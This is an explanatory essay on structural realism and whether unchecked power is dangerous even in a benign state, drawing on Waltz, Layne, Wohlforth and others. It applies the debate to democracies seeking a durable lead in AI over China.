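# Whether unbalanced power is dangerous even in the hands of a benign state

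## What unbalanced power and a benign state mean

In international relations, unbalanced power is power so much greater than that of any rival or likely coalition that no outside force can check its holder. Structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, regard such a state as a danger to others whatever its character. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." Many liberals disagree, holding that a state's motives, record or constitution can make great power safe, and that the world may do better under one decent leading state than among several wary rivals.

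Artificial intelligence has made the question current. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, and use powerful AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that backed it. He hoped the coalition might turn a head start into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Amodei has since called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he still urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV reported in *Trump Has Few Good Options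 To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026). President Trump attacked the call to slow down but agrees with Amodei that China must not catch up.

This case for a democratic lead combines two arguments. The first is that democracies would use a lead well because their governments answer to voters. The second is that somebody will lead, and an autocracy would use the position far worse. A reader can accept the second argument and still doubt that a democratic lead would be safe.

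### Anarchy, poles and balancing

In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than chaos. A shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police. A government whose neighbour seizes a province can appeal to allies and to the United Nations, but nobody has both the duty and the power to come to its aid. Waltz concludes that no state can be sure its friends will remain friends, so each must look to its own defence. In his view, neither nuclear weapons nor the spread of democracy has changed that. His argument does not depend on rulers being wicked. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he rejects the assumption that an innate human lust for power is enough to cause war.

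Polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in the system. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the usual definition of a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to pursue their goals (population, territory, raw materials, economy, armed force and competent institutions) and that excels in all of them. They report that scholars largely agree that, by this definition, the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

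Balancing means acting to offset a stronger state. A government can build up its own strength, which scholars call internal balancing, or form alliances, which they call external balancing. The coalitions that fought Napoleon were external balancing. China's effort to make its own chips and AI models, on which NDTV reports heavy state spending, fits the definition of internal balancing, though a government might fund the same factories only for economic gain.

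The security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, arises because it is hard to read motives from such acts. Suppose two neighbours each want only to be left alone, and one buys tanks to guard its border. The other can see the tanks but not the motive, so it buys tanks too, which the first takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer without being any safer. When power is unbalanced, the weaker state has the same grounds for worry, and no purchase or alliance would be enough to remove them.

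Real cases approach the strict definition of unbalanced power without fully meeting it. Waltz applied the term to the United States in 2000. In the same article he asked whether Washington would risk the destruction of Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego if China had a few more long-range missiles than American officials thought, and he plainly expected the answer to be no. So a far weaker state could still impose one check on the strongest state in the world. Something like the "decisive strategic advantage" that some writers expect from AI would meet the strict definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for a lead so great that its holder could disarm every opponent with little loss to itself and then keep its place. Whether AI could deliver such a lead is disputed, and Anthropic's 2026 paper describes the contest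 with China as ongoing, with no finish line.

### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Writers often use "unipolarity", "hegemony" and "empire" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Ikenberry and colleagues use "unipolarity" to refer to who has the material resources, and "hegemony" and "empire" to refer to political relationships.

A system is unipolar when only one state qualifies as a pole. The standard example is the United States after the Soviet collapse. In 2009 it accounted for roughly a fifth of the world's output and 43 per cent of the world's military spending. That spending took only about 4 per cent of US national income, compared with an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970. These figures are now old, and some scholars who described the system as unipolar expected that to end one day, but the concept does not depend on the figures.

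Hegemony is leadership in which one state sets the main rules and others go along, willingly or grudgingly. The American position among its allies in western Europe is an example. Waltz cites a senior European diplomat who said that Europeans could accept American leadership but not the leadership of another European state. Such consent can exist without great fear, and Waltz thinks it has kept a balance of power from forming in Europe.

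Empire goes further and means control over how another people is governed. British rule in India was an empire in this sense, because officials who answered to London made the laws, raised the taxes and commanded the army there. Britain ruled India while several other great powers opposed it in Europe, so a state can have an empire in a world that is not unipolar. The single pole in a unipolar world, in turn, may have no colonies, and it may often fail to get its way, because having resources is different from having influence.

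People argue over which word to use because the choice implies a judgement about consent. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that some people privately use "hegemony" for the plan Amodei calls an entente. Tegmark thinks the plan is bad for American security, whatever it is called.

### Three senses of "benign"

Waltz's article contains three ideas of a good state. It refers to "benign intent", to a dominant power that behaves with "moderation, restraint, and forbearance", and to the "internal excellence" of some states. These phrases describe intentions, conduct and institutions respectively. People tend to mix these ideas when they call a state benign, but each requires different evidence. Intentions are hard for outsiders to see and can change suddenly. Outsiders can see conduct, but only up to the present. Institutions are also visible and usually outlast the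 people who serve in them, but they may have been built to protect citizens and do little for foreigners.

A state can have any two of good intentions, good institutions and good conduct without the third, as an invented case shows. Norland has an elected parliament, independent courts and a navy stronger than those of all its neighbours together. When an epidemic breaks out on Vesk, a small island republic, Norland's prime minister sincerely wants to save lives there. Her ships close every port on Vesk without asking its government, parliament approves, and the islanders lose the fishing season and go hungry. Her intentions and Norland's institutions are good, but the conduct is not. Her successor despises the islanders and would gladly annex them, but he is occupied with an election and never does. Under him the intentions are bad, but the conduct is harmless and the institutions are as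 sound as before. Later a general overthrows Norland's parliament. He happens to love Vesk, where he spent his childhood, and he pays for its hospitals and sends no warships. Norland's intentions and conduct towards Vesk are now good, but it has no good institutions left, and the islanders cannot know what the next general will be like.

Most arguments for a democratic lead in AI rest on institutions. Anthropic's stated reason is that elected governments should be responsible for the technology's rules. That is a reason to expect better intentions and conduct, but it guarantees neither. Waltz complains that citizens of democracies tend to think their countries good "aside from what they do". His examples include American efforts to undermine Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, although he allows that the policy may have been wise. Institutions can also decay. Amodei, in *The Adolescence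 of Technology* (2026), supports arming democracies with AI but warns that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a government might get round the safeguards that normally keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens.

### Three claims about the danger

Writers who call unbalanced power dangerous may be making any of three claims.

*It frightens others.* Even if a dominant state behaves with restraint, Waltz argues, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. This can be true of a state that never harms anyone. Even mistaken fear can do damage, because frightened governments arm, form alliances and sometimes strike first. Chinese reactions to the American lead in AI are a current example. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's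 call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry was answering American charges that Chinese firms had copied American models, so its words are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear. But they do show that a state meant to stay behind may not be reassured when the leading state says it will keep its lead for the good of the world.

*It leads its holder into harmful or wasteful acts.* The dominant state may intervene where it should not, neglect what it should attend to, or spend more lives and money than the results justify. Waltz argues that a state facing no serious threat has wide latitude, and its policy becomes capricious. Testing this claim requires comparing how states act when rivals constrain them with how they act when rivals do not.

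*It harms the holder's own strength or liberty.* Waltz says that dominant powers take on too many tasks beyond their borders and weaken themselves in the long run. The threat to liberty is separate, since a state can grow stronger abroad while its citizens lose control of it. Amodei's worry about safeguards is about this second threat. Of the three claims, only this one gives the dominant state's citizens a selfish reason to care.

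The claims are independent. A colonial power may grow richer and stronger by plundering its subjects. A state may exhaust itself defending grateful allies who do not fear it. Evidence for one claim therefore does not support the others without further argument, and a reply to one may not answer the others. If Norland proved that its intentions towards Vesk were good, the islanders would have less to fear for the time being, but its blockades might still be unwise.

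### What "potential danger" commits a realist to

Waltz calls unbalanced power a *potential* danger, which is a claim about risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose each government of a dominant state has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing grave harm with its unchecked power. The probability that at least one of ten successive governments does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

One well-behaved leader is almost no evidence against such a claim, because a harmless term in office was 95 per cent likely even if the claim is true. Someone who began at even odds between this claim and the hypothesis that the state is perfectly safe would, after one good government, put the probability of perfect safety at about 51 per cent. After twenty good governments in a row, they would put it at about 74 per cent. A single disaster refutes perfect safety, but it does not establish that unbalanced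 power was the cause, since states with strong rivals also start disastrous wars.

So the claim can be tested, but only with a long record and a comparison with states that rivals did hold in check. Such a risk would not by itself show that a state ought to give up its lead, because that depends on what would replace the lead.

The arithmetic also applies to how long a lead lasts. Amodei hopes for a durable advantage, but the longer an advantage lasts, the more governments will hold it, including future ones that nobody can judge yet. By his argument, a durable advantage would also keep an autocracy out of the same position for just as long, which is his main reason for wanting it.

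## The structural realist argument that unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it

Waltz argued against unbalanced power in three articles written between 1991 and 2000. The earliest, *America as a Model for the World* (1991), begins with the claim that a state's position does much to shape its policy, whatever its ideology. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union, which had opposite ideologies and similar power. In the early 1960s Washington undertook what he called the largest peacetime military build-up the world had seen, even though it was well ahead in strategic weapons and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was trying to cut his conventional forces and make do with a minimal nuclear deterrent. Moscow then followed. For most of the Cold War each side soon matched the other's advances, and the United States, the liberal democracy of the two, almost always moved first.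 This gives some reason to doubt that good institutions alone make a great power cautious.

The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time Waltz published *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993). He observed that no other country now held the United States in check, and he expected others, alone or together, to bring American power back into balance. He ended by hoping that the United States would show forbearance and let other countries make their own mistakes, but added that he would not bet on it. He repeated the remark in a 2000 article, which sets out the argument most fully.

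### The argument step by step

Waltz did not number his premises, but his remarks add up to an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Where a state has no rival to act as a counterweight, its internal impulses decide its policy. These include its elections, its lobbies, its ideals and its leaders' ambitions.
3. The powerful define peace, justice and well-being to their own liking, and their definitions may conflict with what others want.
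4. A government that behaves with moderation today cannot bind the governments that come after it.
5. Therefore other countries have reason to fear a dominant state, even one that means well.

A well-meaning state with unchecked power may do harm now, because it acts on its own idea of the good and nobody can stop it. Even if it does no harm now, a later government may. Showing that the state's idea of justice matches everyone else's therefore answers only the first concern. To defeat the whole argument, a critic must show that some authority stands above the state, or that something other than rival powers reliably restrains it. Most liberal replies look for that restraint in elections, courts or treaties.

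Few scholars dispute that states lack a common authority, but a dominant state can partly act as one. The American political scientist Christopher Layne, who developed Waltz's argument in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), draws on Robert Gilpin's point that a leading power makes the system around it more hierarchic and less anarchic, as the United States did in western Europe after 1945. The leader can keep order among smaller countries, but it still answers to nobody itself. The structural realist argument therefore needs only the narrower claim that no authority stands above the strongest state.

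### Why the absence of threat makes policy capricious

Waltz argues that while the Soviet Union threatened everyone in the Western camp, the United States protected western Europe and Japan because its own security seemed to require it. The allies could count on this protection, although they sometimes doubted that an American president would risk his own cities for theirs. After the Soviet collapse, American vital interests were seldom at stake, so policy followed the shifting concerns of domestic politics. In 1991 General Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, said he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung".

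Waltz uses Bosnia as an example of American caprice. Yugoslavia fell apart and genocidal war followed, but the United States failed to respond until Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election. In Waltz's view, it then acted to preserve its leadership in Europe and not for its own security. The danger of this caprice for the Bosnians was years of American inaction.

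A capricious state, then, may neglect others as easily as meddle with them. Brookings' *Superpowers Don't Get to Retire* recounts how Americans turned against the League of Nations after the First World War and chose a far more restrained foreign policy. Other great powers still existed in 1920, so this is not a case of unbalanced power, but it shows that domestic impulses can lead a strong country to withdraw as well as expand. Waltz's premise better supports the prediction that a dominant state's policy will be erratic than the prediction that the state will expand.

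### NATO and Central America as evidence

Waltz had expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War and eventually disappear. Instead it took in new members in eastern Europe, which he attributed largely to American domestic politics. President Clinton promoted enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, where many voters had roots in eastern Europe. Arms makers lobbied for it because they hoped to sell to the new members. Lech Walesa and Vaclav Havel, heroes of the Polish and Czech struggles against communism, were demanding entry, and turning them away would have given the Republicans an issue to campaign on. Waltz thought the policy foolish because it alienated Russia, nudged it towards China and added to America's burdens, while the new members' real problems were economic.

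NATO enlargement shows that a state without rivals can adopt a major policy for mostly domestic reasons and face few consequences at first. It is weaker evidence that the policy endangered others, since the Poles and Czechs wanted to join. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has not settled the dispute. Critics of enlargement see the invasion as the hostility Waltz predicted, while supporters see it as proof that Russia's neighbours needed protection.

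The example also gives Waltz's theory little support, because realists could fit it to the theory whichever way it turned out. Waltz attributed the failure of his forecast to having underestimated "America's folly", and if NATO had dissolved, realists would have counted that as a success too.

Waltz finds little evidence of American self-restraint in Central America over a century without countervailing power. In the 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan waters, then denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which it had previously accepted. It also invaded Panama in breach of the charter of the Organization of American States, which it had helped to found. In both cases international law favored the weaker country, but nobody could enforce it.

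But both episodes took place before the Soviet Union broke up, when the United States still had a rival of comparable power. Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, argues that since the late 1940s the United States has followed one grand strategy, which he calls preponderance. NSC-68, a secret 1950 strategy paper, described it as a policy the country "would probably pursue even if there were no Soviet Union". A Hoover Institution essay likewise finds that presidents of both parties have insisted on military supremacy since 1945. If American conduct was much the same before and after the Soviet collapse, the loss of the Soviet counterweight cannot explain it.

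Waltz's work suggests a possible reply. He notes in passing that weak and divided states may find it impossible to combine against a dominant one, and that this has long been the condition of the Western Hemisphere. On this reading, power was unbalanced in the Caribbean even though it was balanced in the world as a whole. The United States put 23,000 troops into the Dominican Republic within a week, but it sent none into Soviet-held eastern Europe. Supporting the argument requires comparisons like this, between places where a state could meet resistance and places where it could not. But this comparison is imperfect, because American leaders often justified these interventions as a defence against communism, so the rivalry with Moscow may have caused some of them.

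### Who decides what justice requires

Waltz does not accuse American leaders of insincerity. He quotes a senior official who said the Reagan administration debated whether it had a right to dictate another country's form of government. The administration concluded that it had no right to subvert a democratic government but did have a right to subvert an undemocratic one. Washington thus wrote the rule and decided which countries it covered. Being elected had not protected Allende's government in Chile a decade earlier.

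Small states also define justice to suit themselves, and a powerful state's definition may be the right one. If the United States had intervened early to stop the killing in Bosnia, it would have been right to impose its own idea of justice on the killers. So the premise does not show that the strong judge worse than the weak, but when the strong judge badly, those who disagree cannot make them stop. Layne quotes the political scientist Paul Sharp: "virtue imposed on others is not seen as such by them".

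Layne also cites a 2004 survey of 8,000 people, in which 83 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Europeans agreed that Europe and the United States had different social and cultural values. He uses it to dispute the idea that democracies trust one another because they share values. The survey is weak evidence for this, because people may differ over religion or welfare and still want the same things from American power.

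### Why good conduct today does not settle the matter

Layne cites Robert Jervis's point that a state's intentions can change because people change their minds, new leaders take office, values shift, and new dangers and opportunities appear. This is equally true of a small state such as Denmark, but other states can do less to protect themselves if they have misjudged a dominant one.

Layne spells out this step, which Waltz leaves mostly implicit. When there are several great powers, a government that has misread one of them can still form a coalition against it or leave others to oppose it. When there is only one, no other great power can help correct the mistake. Governments can therefore reasonably fear a dominant state even if it will probably go on behaving well, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

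Liberals answer that a leading state can use institutions to bind its future governments. G. John Ikenberry, whose work Layne discusses, holds that American hegemony is acceptable to other states because it is open and highly institutionalised. Waltz cites Bretton Woods, the postwar monetary system that the United States had led in building, as a counterexample. President Nixon abandoned its central rules in 1971, when the system no longer served American interests. Layne adds that in 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the West German chancellor that the United States could not accept a formula for prior consultation that would limit its freedom to act. Still, Bretton Woods lasted for about a quarter of a century. Such institutions seem able to delay a dominant state's change of course and make it harder, but not to prevent it.

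### Do checks and balances apply between states?

America's founders warned against power without checks and balances, and Waltz asks, without elaborating, whether unbalanced power is any less dangerous in international politics than in national politics. Under the American constitution, Congress controls the money, the president can veto bills and judges can strike down laws. People can support this arrangement without thinking the current president a tyrant, because they want the protection in place whoever wins the next election. Waltz implies that Americans who reason this way at home should understand why foreigners do not want to depend on one great power's good character. The French archbishop François Fénelon reasoned about dominant states in much the same way in the age of Louis XIV.

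The case for a check on power depends on people being exposed to that power, whether or not they form one people. One might object that constitutional checks exist to protect the citizens whom Congress, the president and the courts all claim to serve. Brazil, China and Britain don't serve the same citizens, so it is unclear on whose behalf anyone would divide power among them. But Panamanians were exposed to American power in 1989, and they had no vote in American elections and no seats in Congress. If anything, foreigners need an outside check more than citizens do, because they lack these protections.

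The objection is stronger against the remedy of a foreign rival. A court can check a president peacefully by striking down a law, but one state usually checks another by threatening war, and the Soviet Union balanced the United States with thousands of nuclear warheads. The founders also placed their checks inside a single government. That government now has far more force than any group of its citizens, yet few Americans want a rival army in the country to balance it. A liberal can therefore take the analogy as a reason to want sound institutions inside the leading state, and see no need for a foreign rival. Waltz himself argues that peace depends on "a delicate balance of internal and external restraints", so he would want both.

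The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) doubts the argument for a different reason. It argues that nobody thinks dissident outsiders are bound to crush the United Nations for having too much authority in its own fields, and that many military "overbalances", including NATO's, have benefited the world. People do accept concentrated power when they have agreed to it. But the United Nations is a poor comparison for a dominant state, because it has no army of its own and its members gave it limited authority for limited purposes. NATO is a better comparison, but Waltz sees it mainly as a way to prolong America's grip on European foreign and military policy.

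### What "shape and shove" concedes

Waltz claims less for his theory than its reputation suggests. He uses it to explain the pressures that the distribution of power puts on states, and leaves it to other theories to explain how governments respond. He draws one forecast from it, that other states will eventually restore the balance, though he cannot say when. Whether they do is a large, separate dispute.

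The theory is much less informative about how the dominant state behaves, because the discipline that the theory relies on is weakest where power is most unbalanced. John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist, explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz relied on a process of selection rather than an assumption that governments act rationally. States that adopt successful practices tend to rise, and those that do not "fall by the wayside". Governments can ignore the balance of power, but they suffer for it. This requires rivals strong enough to make them suffer, and a dominant state has few. By Waltz's own account, such a state can ignore the pressures on it with little to fear in the short run.

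An outside check works partly by shaping what a state expects. *The Balance of Power Paradox* reports the political scientist Jack Levy's point that would-be hegemons hold back because they foresee a military coalition against them. If no such coalition is possible, that reason for restraint disappears, though expense, law, conscience and public opinion may remain. The theory therefore implies that one restraint is missing, but not that the leading state will behave badly.

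Waltz supports the prediction with history. He writes that the United States has behaved "as unchecked powers have usually done". He also cites Ted Robert Gurr, who studied 336 polities and agreed with an earlier scholar that empires decay mainly because concentrated power leads to its misuse. That finding is more about how powerful states ruin themselves than about what they do to others.

Waltz also writes that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do, and that a state stronger than all others can decide for itself whether to yield to structural pressure. If a dominant state's internal impulses decide its policy, its character matters a great deal, so Waltz's theory, which set aside the character of states, depends on that character in the case of the most powerful one.

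The claim that unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it is best understood to mean that no state's character is reliable enough for others to depend on it for their safety. It cannot sensibly mean that all states would be equally dangerous. Waltz allows that democracies no doubt have fewer faults than other governments. Many liberals could accept this claim and still greatly prefer one leading state to another.

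### Layne on power and intentions

In 1993 Layne, like Waltz, predicted that new great powers would soon end America's dominance. By 2006 Layne admitted that they had been wrong and gave three reasons. Other major powers felt pressure to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan had internal problems that limited what they could do. It is also harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising. He still held that other states have good reason to fear a dominant one.

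His opponents held that the United States was a benevolent hegemon. Many relied on Stephen Walt's theory that states respond to threats more than to power. In his theory, how threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its nearness, its offensive weapons and how aggressive its intentions seem. A distant country that wants no more territory should therefore alarm few people. Other states also gain from its leadership, which can give them a stable reserve currency, a lender of last resort and safer trade. President George H. W. Bush expressed this view to Congress in 1992, saying that the world "trusts us with power—and the world is right".

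Layne replies that three of Walt's four ingredients of threat closely track military strength, so the theory does not really separate threat from power. He cites Colin Elman's suggestion that when a state nears hegemony, its resources may "drown out" the reassuring effect of distance or good intentions. The leading state then has to convince others that its power does not threaten them, but its strength limits how far it can succeed. Walt himself grants that the strongest state is always a potential threat to the rest.

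Layne also argues that America's allies may fear losing control of their own decisions, rather than being attacked. Most states do not expect an American attack. According to T. V. Paul, whose view Layne reports, this is because the United States generally defends existing borders, has no need to annex territory, and faces several major powers whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. Layne argues that allies may still build up their armed forces to run an independent foreign policy, which he calls "leash-slipping". This extends the argument to America's friends, but the danger to them is much milder.

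Layne goes too far when he concludes that "there are no benevolent hegemons". His evidence shows that American governments acted alone when they thought it necessary, as in the Suez crisis, Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that others often resented it. It does not show that other countries were worse off on the whole under American leadership. In a 2006 survey he cites, Europeans rated the United States a greater threat to international stability than China or Iran. Yet their governments stayed in NATO, which is hard to explain if American power outweighed every other consideration.

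### Is "potential danger" too weak to refute?

One decent government cannot refute a claim about risk, but a comparison can count against it, and western Europe after 1991 is a fair test. With the Soviet Union gone, the European allies could not check the United States militarily, yet it invaded none of them. Waltz reports that in 1991 a senior American official, Reginald Bartholomew, warned European governments against taking independent positions on defence, and that the Bush administration quickly put a stop to French and German ideas for a separate European defence. The Europeans lost some freedom of action, but that hardly compares with the invasion of Panama. Since neither the Europeans nor the Panamanians could check the United States, some of the difference in how it treated them must come from something other than the balance of power, such as shared institutions, trade, or the trouble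 that a large, rich country can cause when it is angry.

Counting wars would not settle whether unchecked power is dangerous. Waltz observes that powerful states often get peacefully what weaker ones must fight for. Nuno Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* that a world with one great power is not peaceful, but the danger would remain even if it were. A proper test would have to include what weaker governments give up because they see no point in resisting, but a government that gives way early may leave no public record of the dispute.

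## Whether other states balance against a leader, and whether one dominant power brings war

In Waltz's argument, other states' only remedy against a dominant power is to balance against it until it no longer dominates. If they reliably did so, unbalanced power would be a temporary danger. Waltz expected other states to do this to the United States after 1991. But in 2006, by the figures that Ikenberry and colleagues give, the United States spent more than ten times as much on its armed forces as China did, and no other major power had formed an alliance against it.

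Waltz's forecast is hard to test because he left it unclear what he was forecasting. The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, finds two versions in Waltz's main book. In one, competition pushes states to behave alike, so most of them should oppose the strongest. In the other, balances keep re-forming whatever most states do. The Napoleonic Wars fit only the second version. Most states did not balance against France. Many sided with it, which scholars call bandwagoning, and Austria fought almost alone in 1809. Yet a few determined great powers eventually defeated France and restored the balance.

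### Why no coalition formed after the Cold War

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for balancing to make sense. The United States led in every kind of power, so a rival could not make up for weakness in one with strength in another. Two oceans also separated it from the other large states, which lay close together. A country in Europe or Asia that armed against the United States would alarm its neighbours first, and they could turn to Washington for help.

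Wohlforth also thought an alliance was a poor substitute for a single strong state, because its members quarrel over money and command, and each hopes the others will do the fighting. Earlier coalitions had overcome these problems to oppose France, Germany and the Soviet Union, but those powers were on the same continent as the states they frightened. He thought the main threat to the new order was that the Americans would lose interest in running it.

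Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, noted that Russia's decline had sped up and Japan had stagnated since a columnist announced America's "unipolar moment" more than a decade earlier. Their book *World Out of Balance* (2008) argued more generally that balancing may stop a state from becoming dominant but no longer works once it is. In a special issue on *World Out of Balance* (2011), one contributor objected that the same conditions give other states little reason to cooperate with the leader, which would hinder Brooks and Wohlforth's proposal that Washington rebuild the world's institutions. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in *Foreign Affairs* on their more recent work, another critic argued that a challenger needs only enough equipment of adequate quality. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and has since become a major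 producer of chips.

Brooks and Wohlforth mean their argument to reassure Americans, but it may worry other countries. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that no state can balance against the leader, then Waltz is right that nothing outside the leader restrains it.

Nuno Monteiro explains China's restraint differently. In an outline of *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2013), he argues that China held back because its nuclear weapons already guaranteed its survival and because the United States let its economy grow. He compares China with earlier military challengers and concludes that the size of the power gap cannot be the reason. On his account, whether a challenge comes depends on the leader's policy. If Washington tried to slow China's economic growth, as it arguably does by limiting chip sales, it would give Beijing a reason to build forces well beyond a nuclear deterrent.

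Michael Beckley disputes this in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015). He argues that if nuclear weapons make total war unthinkable, they may make a short conventional war seem safe, and that Chinese leaders have invested heavily in the means to win one. Monteiro stressed that China's defence budget stayed at about 2 per cent of national income. Beckley replies that it still grew by 170 per cent in a decade because the economy grew so fast. The United States spent only about 1 per cent in the late nineteenth century, while it was pushing the European powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

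### Threats, soft balancing and the allies since 2025

Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, not against power alone. By his theory, a third reason no coalition formed against the United States is that most large states did not think it meant to attack them. Walt expected military balancing to remain unlikely unless the leader made a serious effort to expand. Until then, he expected that weak states would tend to side with the leader and middling states would turn to one another so that they depended on it less.

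Other scholars thought balancing had begun in a milder form. In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described "soft balancing", in which governments use diplomacy, international bodies and trade to make a strong state's policies harder to carry out, without arming against it. Their main example was the effort by France, Germany and Russia to deny the United States UN approval for the invasion of Iraq.

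Brooks and Wohlforth answered in the same year that more ordinary motives explain such cases. Governments may want export earnings or votes at home, worry about a neighbour, or simply think the policy is wrong. A government that opposes a war because it expects the war to go badly is not trying to limit American power. This is a strong objection, because a theory that counts every disagreement as balancing can never be proved wrong. Whatever the motive, the opposition had little effect. Monteiro observes that once Washington was plainly determined to invade, no major power did much to stop it.

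Events since 2025 are a new test of whether states respond more to power or to threat. The United States did not suddenly become more powerful that year, but its allies had new reasons to doubt its intentions. Shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. The European Union set up a €150 billion loan scheme for arms, with rules that favour European manufacturers. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers to act together.

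Little of this is balancing against the United States. Trump had demanded the extra spending, and Russia's war in Ukraine gave Europeans a separate reason for it. No ally left NATO or sought protection from Moscow or Beijing. The preference for European weapons looks more like hedging, which means reducing dependence on a partner while keeping the partnership. It also fits what Layne calls leash-slipping. The timing suggests that perceived intentions matter, as Walt holds, since decades of overwhelming American power had not led Europeans to do as much. The response so far makes the allies somewhat less dependent on Washington, but it would not stop Washington from doing something it was determined to do.

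### The historical record beyond one case

The United States since 1991 is a single case, so scholars have looked further back. In 2007 Wohlforth and eight colleagues published eight case studies of international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. They asked whether the states in each system prevented any one state from dominating the others. Their findings were inconsistent with a general tendency towards balance. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame their rivals. Threatened states often left the fighting to others, or recognised the main danger too late. The difficulty of governing conquered territory often held conquerors back more than coalitions did.

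This is good evidence against a law that balances always return. It is weaker evidence about how often they fail, because the team studied only eight systems, which differ greatly, and choosing other centuries or drawing a system's boundaries differently might change the count. Balancing can also fail when the danger is real, as it did with Rome and Qin, since the peoples they defeated lost their independence.

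In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Jack Levy and William Thompson summarised their earlier finding that great powers have systematically combined against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they statistically compared the coalitions of the last five centuries in Europe with those in the global system, where the leading states were sea powers. Coalitions against the leader were much rarer in the global system. As sea power became more concentrated, these coalitions became fewer and smaller, and alliances with the leader became more numerous and larger.

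Levy and Thompson explain the difference by arguing that sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, and that a navy cannot occupy a large country. They conclude that other states fear a dominant land power because of its strength alone, but fear a dominant sea power only because of how it behaves. The United States, with oceans on both sides and a huge navy, looks more like the sea powers, which would explain why its lead did not provoke a coalition.

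Fiammenghi objects that Levy and Thompson treat Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers in their day, although neither came close to dominating the others, so there was little reason for anyone to combine against them. The study also counts alliances, which leaves out a rival that builds its own fleet. States may ally with a dominant sea power because they do not fear it or because they see no hope of resisting it. Counting alliances does not distinguish these motives, and only the first supports the idea that the leader is harmless.

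### The power-security curve

Fiammenghi tries to reconcile the evidence for balancing with the evidence against it. He defines power as a state's share of the capabilities in the system, and security as its probability of survival. He argues that as power grows, security rises, then falls, then rises again.

A weak state that grows stronger becomes a more useful ally and a harder target, and it is not yet strong enough to be worth opposing. As it keeps growing, its allies need extra protection less and it controls them more, so some leave. Neutral states, which will have to submit if it wins, start to side against it. Beyond a certain point, the leader loses more from these defections than it gains from its own growth. If it grows stronger still, even all the others together cannot defeat it, so they give up and side with it.

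The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row divides the world's military strength into four parts that add up to 100. The crude measure of security is the strength on the leader's side as a share of the strength of all states that have taken a side.

| Leader | Its allies | Its opponents | Neutral | Leader's security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 of 40, or 50% |
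| 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 50 of 65, or 77% |
| 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 45 of 95, or 47% |
| 48 | 22 | 10 | 20 | 70 of 80, or 88% |

A leader with 40 per cent of the world's strength is slightly less safe than one with 10 per cent. As its share grows from 30 to 40 per cent, it loses allies with 15 per cent of the world's strength and gains opponents with 35 per cent.

Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at about one-third of the system's military capabilities, a figure he takes from Levy and Thompson's work on European land powers. He puts the second at about 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent at which the leader equals all the others combined, because coalitions waste strength. If the others lose a fifth of their combined 55 per cent through poor coordination, they can bring only 44 to bear against the leader's 45.

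Some historical cases fit Fiammenghi's curve. France was safest around 1740, when it was strong but not overwhelming. In 1807 it was the strongest power in Europe but in growing danger. Germany was more secure in 1887, under Bismarck's treaties, than in 1908, when it was much stronger. Fiammenghi uses these cases to illustrate the curve but does not test it against a full list of great powers.

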